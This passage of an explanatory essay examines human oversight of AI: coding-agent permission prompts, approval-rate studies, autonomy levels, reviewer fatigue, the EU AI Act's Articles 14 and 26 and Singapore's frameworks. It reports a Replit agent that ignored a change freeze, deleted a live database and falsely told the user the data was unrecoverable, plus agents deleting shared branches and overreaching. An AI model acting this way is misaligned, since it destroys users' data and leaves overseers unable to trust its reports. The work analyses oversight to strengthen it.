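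Detailed records hold a great deal of personal information about applicants, and a log of every page an officer opens also makes it possible to watch her all day. A company may be tempted to keep very few records, since they can prove it was at fault. Courts can counter this by holding missing evidence against the party that should have had it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of 380 dollars each way.

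The tribunal member's decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada lists every fare, charge and tax, so readers can find and correct his arithmetic mistakes without knowing how he came to make them. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which makes $1,640.36, but he put the total at $1,630.36. He also added up the parts of the reduced outbound fare to $474.23 instead of $464.23. Each mistake lowered Moffatt's damages by $10, so the award should have been $670.88 instead of $650.88.

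## Approving the actions of coding agents one by one

Ordering a company to pay damages, as a tribunal can do when an airline's chatbot makes a mistake, does not restore a deleted database. Makers of coding agents have therefore often had the software ask the user for permission before it acts. Users almost always grant it. Usage data, surveys and one well-documented accident suggest that limiting the damage an agent can do matters more than how often a person approves its actions.

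### How a coding agent works

Suppose the bank's software passes only the first 100 pages of the baker's file to the model, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent searches the bank's code for the limit, reads the three files that mention it and changes a line in one of them. It then runs the tests, which are small programs that check whether the software still works as intended. One test fails, so the agent edits a second file and runs the tests again.

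Before a command written by the model runs, the surrounding program shows it to the programmer in a permission prompt. The programmer can allow it, refuse it or tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published in March 2026, the company's coding agent asked by default before every file write and shell command. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, and it can do almost anything the user can do, including deleting files and sending data elsewhere. Even the small repair at the bank would produce several prompts.

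### What happens at the prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users have at some point switched them off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

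A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests are harmless. If 2 requests in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8 percent. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to plant dangerous requests and count how many the reviewers refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people approving an agent's actions one by one would catch a dangerous command. It used 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which another model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. The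 testers caught only 6 that the check had let through, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic published these results when it made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no data of their own to lose, and programmers may look harder at commands on their own machines. Willison accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it would still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents going beyond their instructions, Anthropic found that the check missed 17 percent, and advised against using it in place of careful human review of high-stakes systems.

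These figures all come from one company's product. Independent researchers have mostly had to ask developers about their habits instead. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they use agents more. The sample was not representative, but the results give some reason to doubt that developers who review code carefully also check every action carefully before approving it.

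Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired. If the bank's programmer has allowed forty commands in a row, the software should not infer that she wants it to allow the forty-first. They also suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one command or ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a folder with one command can try to delete it with another.

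Writing the rules in advance may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues summarize an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Most of the actions that went too far had explicit human approval.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

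In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days building an application with an agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the software. According to SaaStr, he declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept making changes and deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

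Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. That explanation is plausible but may not be faithful. The agent also told him, falsely, that he could not restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his later post saying that the rollback had worked. Lemkin understood the agent's statement, but it nearly led him to give up on data he could recover.

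His warnings failed because they were only text in the model's input. An instruction makes some outputs less likely, but a permission setting in the surrounding program determines whether a command can run at all. According to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

A prompt before the deletion would have given Lemkin a chance to stop it, but he might well have approved it. SaaStr had assumed that the application's preview and live versions used separate databases, but they shared one, so a request to clear a table could have looked like routine work on test data. Approving a plan would probably not have helped, since the deletion seems to have been a reaction to something unexpected. Reviewing the finished work could have revealed the loss but not prevented it.

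The most useful review would have covered the whole system before the work began. A reviewer who checked the agent's access would have found that it could write to the live database. This check takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to predict which command the agent will run.

Replit's response followed the same reasoning. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live data, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. He was responding to a customer with a large audience, and the reports mention no regulator or court that required him to respond. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. When a user publishes a new version, the software flags changes that could remove data, lets her test them on a copy and applies them only after she approves.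 She therefore still reviews changes, but only at publication and with a description of the consequences. This review can still fail if she approves without reading the warning.

### Approving a plan, reviewing the result or watching the work

Instead of approving each action, a user can approve a plan, review the finished change, or watch the agent and interrupt it. People combine these methods, and each misses different mistakes.

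Users scrutinize plans much more than single actions. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Plans are easier to judge because they describe the work in ordinary words, and users usually have a view of how they want it done. But users may reject many plans only because they prefer another design, so the 39 percent doesn't show how many dangerous plans they catch.

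Approval of a plan also covers only what the plan says. In a case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on his own computer. If the agent had first proposed a plan that read "delete old branches", the user could have approved it without noticing the misunderstanding.

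In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning together with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Many developers treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done. Relying on the plan saves time, but one of them had seen an agent make an important technical decision, lose track of it hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the project.

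The developers talked most about reviewing the finished change. Software tools show which lines an agent added or removed, and the user can discard the changes before they affect anyone. One developer said he read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. Reviewing has to start again after each correction, because the agent may have changed something else.

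A review of the finished code misses actions that leave no trace in it. Suppose the agent repairing the bank's software uploads the baker's file to an outside website to test how it handles 140 pages. A reviewer could read every line of the finished code, find no faults, and still not know that the bank had disclosed the baker's tax returns. To find that out, the reviewer would need the log of the agent's actions.

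Some developers want to check work partway through. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey in which 11 of 21 experienced users preferred an agent to check in at key milestones, and another 2 wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred intermediate checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end. Both results concern preferences, which may differ from what helps people catch mistakes.

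Watching an agent works only if the user is paying attention and has time to react, and a deletion can take less than a second. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. The longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

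### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the user's role. It illustrates the levels with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | The user is | How they work together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | The user plans and directs the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report on request. |
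| 2 | a collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks. The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time. |
| 3 | a consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. |
| 4 | an approver | The agent involves the user only when it needs a password, cannot continue or is about to do something consequential. |
| 5 | an observer | The agent works alone. The user can read its log and switch it off. |

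Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The same model with the same tools could run at any of the five levels. A company that buys a more powerful model therefore doesn't have to give it more freedom.

They see a danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4, and ask how an agent can reliably identify which actions are consequential. A product that asks for approval of every command doesn't need to identify them, but it makes the rubber stamping worse. It limits the user to approving actions, yet interrupts her as often as if she were directing the work herself.

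The levels are harder to use than they look in the table. Participants in a pilot of Wu and colleagues' survey found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. The level is also a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do. A level 5 agent that can only use a calculator is much safer than a level 4 agent that can delete a live database.

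### Why reversibility and reach matter more than the number of prompts

An action is reversible if someone can undo it with acceptable effort and expense. Its reach is the range of people, data and systems it affects. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action and how practical it is to undo, not on who authorized it.

Anthropic combined the two properties into a harm scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Similar commands can fall at opposite ends of the scale. Sending code to the team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may disclose trade secrets. A reviewer who reads the command without checking where it sends the code cannot tell which she is approving.

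An example with invented figures shows how much reversibility matters. Suppose one in a thousand requests to delete live data is a mistake, and each mistake costs a company $500,000. The expected loss is $500 per request. A reviewer who catches 14 percent of the mistakes, about the share that Anthropic's testers caught, reduces the expected loss to $430. If staff can instead restore the data from a tested backup for $500, the expected loss falls to 50 cents, even if nobody reads the request.

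Backups can't undo the harm from some actions, such as sending an email that a customer has already read or revealing a password to an outsider. The company can deny the agent permission to take such actions, or require approval from someone who has few other requests to consider and can see what the action would affect. Asking for approval less often is probably not enough, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

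Changes to code inside a project, by contrast, are easy to review and undo, because version control shows what changed and keeps earlier versions. For this reason, Anthropic's automated mode allows such edits without a check. The programmer at the bank could safely let the agent make twenty edits and then review them together, as long as the agent cannot deploy them itself.

Most agent actions seem fairly harmless. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, were irreversible. A Claude model classified the actions from limited context, and some of them may have been simulations.

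In the same data, a human appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones, so the most demanding work does not seem to get the closest supervision. Wu and colleagues found that developers' reports of agent autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. Personal habit may therefore affect how much freedom an agent gets more than the task does.

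Users also need to know what they can undo. Lemkin's data was recoverable throughout, but the agent told him it wasn't, and for a time he had no other source. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems show more clearly which actions can be reversed. This information should come from the software that keeps the backups, because the agent may invent it.

### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

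A company that asks users for fewer approvals relies more on their ability to recognize trouble. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, with the way current agents are designed, "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing down this ability.

The argument builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more work a machine takes over, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are to step in on the rare occasions when they must. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse. Users have to follow long records of plans, commands and results that appear faster than they can read them, while also pursuing their own task. They approve prompts out of fatigue, and over months they lose the expertise that would let them spot a mistake. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training,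 the next model may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept.

They propose six groups of remedies:

- friction at important moments, such as having the user record her own view before she sees the agent's;
- fewer and better-placed decisions, with firm limits on what the agent may do unasked and review of related changes as a batch;
- checks on the reviewing itself, such as planted errors, or a warning when review times fall while approvals stay constant;
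- training in judging AI output, and regular practice at the work without AI;
- breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts;
- reviewers who have the necessary expertise, gain nothing from approving and have no output targets that discourage scrutiny.

Several of these measures have drawbacks or uncertain benefits. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment committed to a view first and still made frequent errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that checks on reviewers are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Separating the reviewer from the person who benefits is hard when one programmer both wants the repair and approves the commands. Batch review and firm limits seem easier to adopt, and they fit what developers ask for. In more than half of the responses Wu and colleagues received about granting more autonomy, developers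 called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

Anthropic interprets the behaviour of experienced users more favourably. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It argues against laws requiring approval of every action, saying they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

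The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than it appears. If experienced users gave the agent tasks that took twice as long, interrupting 9 percent of turns could mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than before. Claude's classification of the reasons also suggests that 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without following its work. A larger share, 32 percent, supplied missing technical information or corrections, which fits Anthropic's interpretation better.

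Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed rarely watched their agents work. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and some relied on cues such as an unusually long run. The researchers suggest that constant watching was unnecessary because the tasks were small. If so, experienced users may be overseeing agents sensibly, relying more on dividing up the work and reviewing the results than on monitoring.

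Neither side has shown what happens to users' skills over time. The testers' decline after 50 prompts may be fatigue, which a break could cure, and it is weak evidence about expertise lost over a year. Mitchell and colleagues draw much of their evidence from other kinds of automation and from early studies of language models. Programmers have reported some warning signs, though. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even changing a font size had taken a long time, because she had not written the code and found it hard to understand. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of 21 users worried about losing their understanding of their own code.

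Anthropic's internal figures show that between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent may have needed less help, but the figures don't show whether the staff would still have recognized a serious mistake. To find out, a company could plant a few mistakes in the same programmers' work each month, have them do some tasks without an agent, and compare the results after a year.

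## The European Union's legal requirement of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, whereas companies that make coding agents can largely decide how closely people supervise those agents. Article 14 of the Act lists what a person overseeing a system must be able to do, but doesn't specify how much of the output they must check. The article will not apply before December 2027. Some researchers doubt that people can do what it requires.

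### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under EU law. The rest are intended for particular uses in eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and law enforcement.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it has stood since July 2026. Whoever supplies a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to:

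- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly, which is interpretability in NIST's sense. If a system gives a job applicant 71 points, the recruiter has to know what 71 means for this vacancy. The article's list of what overseers must be able to do requires less explainability. Overseers must know the system's limitations, for example that it misreads scanned documents, but nothing in the list requires an explanation of how the system produced a particular output. The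 powers to override and stop the system make it fairer to hold the overseer's employer to account for harm, since without them nobody there could have prevented it. The article doesn't create a forum to which companies must answer, but authorities that enforce the Act can question the companies involved, and member states must provide for penalties.

The requirement to be aware of automation bias is the weakest on the list. In the trial in Pakistan, wrong recommendations misled physicians despite their AI training. A supplier could probably meet it with a warning on the screen, which may not change what anyone does.

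The article requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It does not specify whether a person must approve every output, watch the system as it runs or check a sample once a month, and any of these could qualify.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a station camera with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification can catch more false matches. If each reviewer misses 20 of every 100 false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 4 get past both. If the second reviewer can see the first one's decision, or both struggle with the same blurred pictures, the number could be close to 20. The rule does not apply to law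 enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large gap, because police and border guards are among the most likely users of such systems.

### How the supplier and the user divide the work

Under the Act, the provider is the company that supplies a system under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. To do this, the provider can build in safeguards, such as a stop button, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

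The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them.

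Neither article mentions time, although "necessary support" could include enough of it. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources, so the provider's instructions may largely determine how closely anyone reviews the output. An employer must read every application that the system places near the cut-off if the instructions require it. If they only recommend "regular review", the employer may give a recruiter ten minutes a week to do it.

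A bank can meet the monitoring duty by complying with existing financial rules on internal governance. For the baker's bank, those are the supervisors' rules, which also set no minimum for explanations. The bank still has to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system.

### When a language model is high-risk

Article 14 does not cover a general-purpose language model on its own, because the article applies to AI systems and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A chatbot or recruitment tool built from the model is an AI system. Whether that system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents.

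Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. Excluding them only in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the chatbot sorting CVs. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers explicitly advertise uses in recruitment and public administration. Read literally, the draft could make a chatbot high-risk even in an office that uses it only to write newsletters.

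The article does not cover a system built on a language model if the system's purpose is not on the list. A tool that only summarizes meetings about delivery schedules is one example. The article also does not cover a general chatbot if its provider clearly excludes the listed uses everywhere it describes the product. But an employer that uses this chatbot to rank applicants may take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the system's purpose. A small firm that pastes 400 CVs into a chatbot could therefore become responsible for the design of software it cannot alter.

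Some systems on the list are exempt because they only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, or improve something a person has already finished. Systems that profile people can't be exempt, and a provider can't obtain the exemption simply by requiring a human to sign off the results. The European Commission reasons, in the part of the draft on Annex III, that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, the SCHUFA case depended on whether the decision was solely automated. Under the draft, a provider also can't obtain the exemption by splitting a system into parts. If one agent extracts work experience from CVs, another compares it with the job description and a third sorts the results, the Commission will assess them together.

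The draft does not classify systems that assess only companies as high-risk, even if the bank also looks at an owner who is backing her company's loan. If the baker is a sole trader and the model evaluates her personal finances, it would probably be high-risk.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026.

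### Application dates, guidelines and standards

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in 2025, and the EU's legislators adopted it in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product law. The legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review.

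As with Article 86, the rules apply to most systems already in use only if their design later changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit of a particular type and model before the relevant date can keep supplying the same design without meeting the new requirements. In 2029, a private employer could therefore buy a tool for ranking applicants that is exempt from Article 14's oversight requirement because another customer bought the same tool in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Suppliers often replace language models, so how widely the exception applies will depend heavily on whether replacing the model in an existing product counts as a significant design change.

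The same amendment softened a more general duty on providers and deployers of any AI system. They previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now only have to take measures to support staff in developing it. Article 26, once it applies, will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

The Commission has not yet published guidelines on what Article 14 requires in practice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a practical guide to the article, but it refers to the Act's text of June 2024. The most detailed European document is a draft standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from DIN, the German standards institute. The public could comment on it until 7 October 2026. If the final version becomes an official harmonised standard, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with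 the requirements it covers.

The draft standard divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. These categories come closer than the article does to specifying a unit of review. They do not include prior approval of every output, although the draft has separate provisions to prevent the use of unreviewed biometric matches. It also covers reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases in which it is technically impossible for a human to intervene in time. A separate draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is the German standards institute DIN's edition of planned international guidance.

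### A model that ranks job applicants

Suppose a private hospital receives 400 applications for three ward manager posts. A language model scores each applicant out of 100 from their CV and letter, then shows the recruiter the top 20. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat tools that score, rank or shortlist applicants as high-risk, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says this applies even when the recruiter formally makes the decision, if the ranking heavily influences who advances.

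The recruiter needs access to all 400 applications, not only the top 20, with the criteria for each score and links to the passages relevant to them. She will probably notice a weak applicant ranked too high when she reads the CV, but if she sees only the top 20, she will never open the CV of a strong applicant ranked 310th. If the model's output includes a claim that an applicant has never managed staff, she can open page two of the CV and find that he ran a ward for six years.

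She also has to know how much a difference in scores means. If running the same application again can change its score by five points, an applicant with 71 is not reliably better than one with 69, and the order of applicants around the cut-off is partly due to chance. The provider could show a range instead of a single number, which would help her interpret the score correctly more than another paragraph praising the applicant would.

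The person overseeing the tool must be able to put an applicant back on the list, discard the whole ranking and stop the tool. If it sends rejection letters automatically, she must be able to hold them back. She must also be free to use these powers in practice. If each change to the shortlist requires a written justification to a manager and accepting the ranking requires none, she will soon learn to accept the ranking. The opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) similarly argues that the Act requires a human who can override the system, while existing arrangements penalize that person.

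At three minutes per application, reading all 400 would take her 20 hours, and reading the top 20 would take one hour. With two more hours, she could read 40 of the other 380 at random. If ten of those 380 were strong applicants, she would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one, which could alert her to a fault in the tool, but on average she would find only one of the ten. To find the rest, she would have to distrust the ranking and start again, and the hospital would have to give her the time.

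The recruiter is also unlikely to notice if the model favours applicants with local surnames. As with the baker's loan, someone has to compare groups of applicants or rerun applications under other names to detect this. That task fits the hospital's duty to monitor the system better than it fits the recruiter's work on a single vacancy. If nobody does it, the hospital, not the recruiter, answers to the authorities. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant may also be able to demand an explanation of the tool's role.

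### Whether people can do what the article asks

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, published the best-known case against such requirements. He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and found two main flaws. People cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and fail to judge when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a dubious tool by saying that a person checks it, and when the tool causes harm, that person may be blamed instead of the agency or the supplier.

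Much of the experimental evidence on reviewers, including the heart-sound study and Anthropic's test of permission prompts, supports his first claim. But the claim is too strong if it means that reviewers can never do the job. People caught more mistakes when they had independent evidence, which the hospital's recruiter would have if she could open the CVs.

His second objection applies less to Article 14 than to many other policies. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer, and must also meet other requirements, including those on accuracy and data. The article treats oversight as particularly important for risks that persist despite those requirements. Still, a provider with a mediocre ranking tool may find it cheaper to write "a recruiter must review all results" in the instructions than to improve the tool. If the recruiter then misses something, the provider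 can argue that the hospital failed to follow the instructions.

Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review this justification before going ahead. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it doesn't say what evidence a provider needs. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), tests could range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist would confirm that the ranking tool has an override button and that the recruiter has attended a course. In an experiment, the provider would plant 30 badly ranked applicants and count how many of them the recruiters found. Only the experiment would provide the evidence Green asked for, and it would be of little use unless it reproduced the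 recruiters' normal workload.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to human oversight for a different reason. In a talk abstract, *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), he argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore AI advice when it would help them most. He proposes that people bind themselves in advance to following the AI. This could make sense for a task in which the AI is measurably better than people and someone keeps measuring. It would not suit hiring well, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. It also offers no protection when a good system goes wrong.

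### Conditions for effective oversight

In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues responded to doubts about human oversight by setting out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over her own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. If a hospital uses a system to score job applicants, for example, the overseer must be able to stop a rejection letter and read the CV behind a score. She must also be alert enough not to click through the list, and she must want to find the best applicants.

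Article 14 covers power and access to facts fairly well. It touches on self-control only through awareness of automation bias, and it doesn't mention intentions. For example, a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly could have every tool the article requires and still have a reason not to use them. According to Leiden University (2026), Melanie Fink's analysis groups the article's requirements under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Fink also warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

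An employer could find the four conditions impossible to meet for a particular task, so they do not refute Green. But they let the employer discover this before it relies on a reviewer. If the hospital cannot spare more than an hour per vacancy, the recruiter can't check the lower part of the list, and the hospital should probably use the tool only to sort applications by qualification or not use it at all.

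### Checks on the overseers

The legal scholar Johann Laux assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and asks how institutions can limit the damage. Laux derives principles for human oversight from the ways democracies have long constrained officials, such as fixed terms, collective decisions and courts. These principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve and letting others review what they did.

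He also distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects one. If the recruiter must approve each rejection before it is sent, she is helping to make the decision, and the main danger is that she approves without reading. If the tool sends rejections that she can reverse afterwards, she is correcting decisions and may never learn which ones need correcting, which is the main danger in that case. The hospital could guard against careless approval by having two recruiters judge the same sample independently. An easy way for applicants to complain would be better for finding wrong rejections.

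Laux's approach keeps human review while accepting much of Green's evidence, but it is more expensive, and a clinic with one recruiter has no one to rotate with her. The people who check the overseers can also become careless or pass the work to an AI model, and two reviewers who consult the same model are hardly independent. McClune cites a 404 Media report that OpenAI contractors hired to grade its models' answers had used AI to do the grading, and that several lost their jobs over it.

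Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that regulators focus too much on the relationship between one person and one system. Drawing on sociology, Banks treats expertise as something people develop and maintain by working with others. On this view, good oversight depends on how reviewers deal with their colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected by their decisions. AI can weaken these relationships. For example, a recruiter who used to ask a colleague about a puzzling CV may ask a chatbot instead, which is more likely to agree with her. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 percent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so.

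This is a theory about what makes oversight work, and there is little direct evidence that better relationships help people catch more mistakes. But it identifies a source of information that Article 14 neglects. Suppose four recruiters each notice that the tool ranked one experienced nurse with a foreign qualification far down the list. Each may dismiss it as an oddity, but if they discuss it over lunch, they may suspect a fault in the tool. They also need a contact at the provider who will respond, because the hospital cannot repair the model itself.

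The applicants know things that a recruiter can't see in a ranking. Article 26 requires the hospital to tell them that it uses the tool, but not to give them a person to contact. The hospital could include a recruiter's name in each rejection letter and allow two weeks for a reply. If 12 rejected applicants replied that the tool had overlooked their years of running a ward, the recruiter would have good reason to discard the ranking after reading 12 letters instead of 380 applications.

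## Choosing how much to review: official guides and a worked calculation

Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk but doesn't specify how much, so the hospital with 400 applicants has to decide for itself how many applications its recruiter reads. Guides from Singapore and the Financial Stability Board describe the options in more detail, but they don't help an organisation work out how many outputs to check. The organisation can do much of that itself with four numbers and some arithmetic.

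### Singapore's matrix of probability and severity

In 2020 Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published the second edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, a voluntary guide for companies. The guide describes three levels of human involvement, called human in the loop, human over the loop and human out of the loop. At the third level, the system carries out its decisions and nobody can override them.

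To choose a level, a company rates both the likelihood and the severity of harm from a decision as high or low, which gives a matrix with four boxes. The PDPC works through one example, an online shop that recommends food to its customers. A poor recommendation does little harm because customers decide for themselves what to buy, so the shop can leave people out of the loop. The PDPC says the probability of harm could be high or low here, so the choice depends only on severity. The guide doesn't assign a level to the two boxes for severe harm, where the choice is harder.

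A footnote adds other factors, including whether the harm is reversible and whether a person can feasibly take part. Feasibility mattered a great deal to Grab, a ride-hailing company that makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. At ten seconds per review, Grab would need over 800 people working at once to check every allocation. A poor allocation seldom endangers anyone, so Grab keeps people out of the loop and reviews the model's overall performance. Suade Labs, which sells regulatory software to financial institutions, chose a human in the loop because interpreting the results takes expertise and a mistake could be expensive. Computer Weekly reports that DBS Bank considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and put a human over the loop.

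These choices seem reasonable, but two careful companies could use the matrix and reach different results, since each decides what counts as high. The matrix also covers only the harm from a single decision, not the number of decisions. Suppose a system makes 5,000 allocations a minute, and 1 percent of them are mistakes that each cost somebody 50 cents. Each mistake is trivial, but together they cost 36,000 dollars a day.

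The PDPC's description of a human in the loop is also hard to apply to a language model. Under that description, the system should give the person enough information to decide, such as the factors it used and their weights. A scoring formula can supply these, but a language model can only write a list of factors that may not be the ones it used.

### Checkpoints for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has since written a guide for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It keeps the two dimensions, which it calls likelihood and impact, and lists what affects each. A mistake is more likely when the task is complex or the agent is exposed to untrusted web pages. A mistake is worse when the agent can access sensitive data, change that data or take actions that are hard to undo.

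IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent's work impractical at scale. It recommends that people approve actions only at significant checkpoints:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data;
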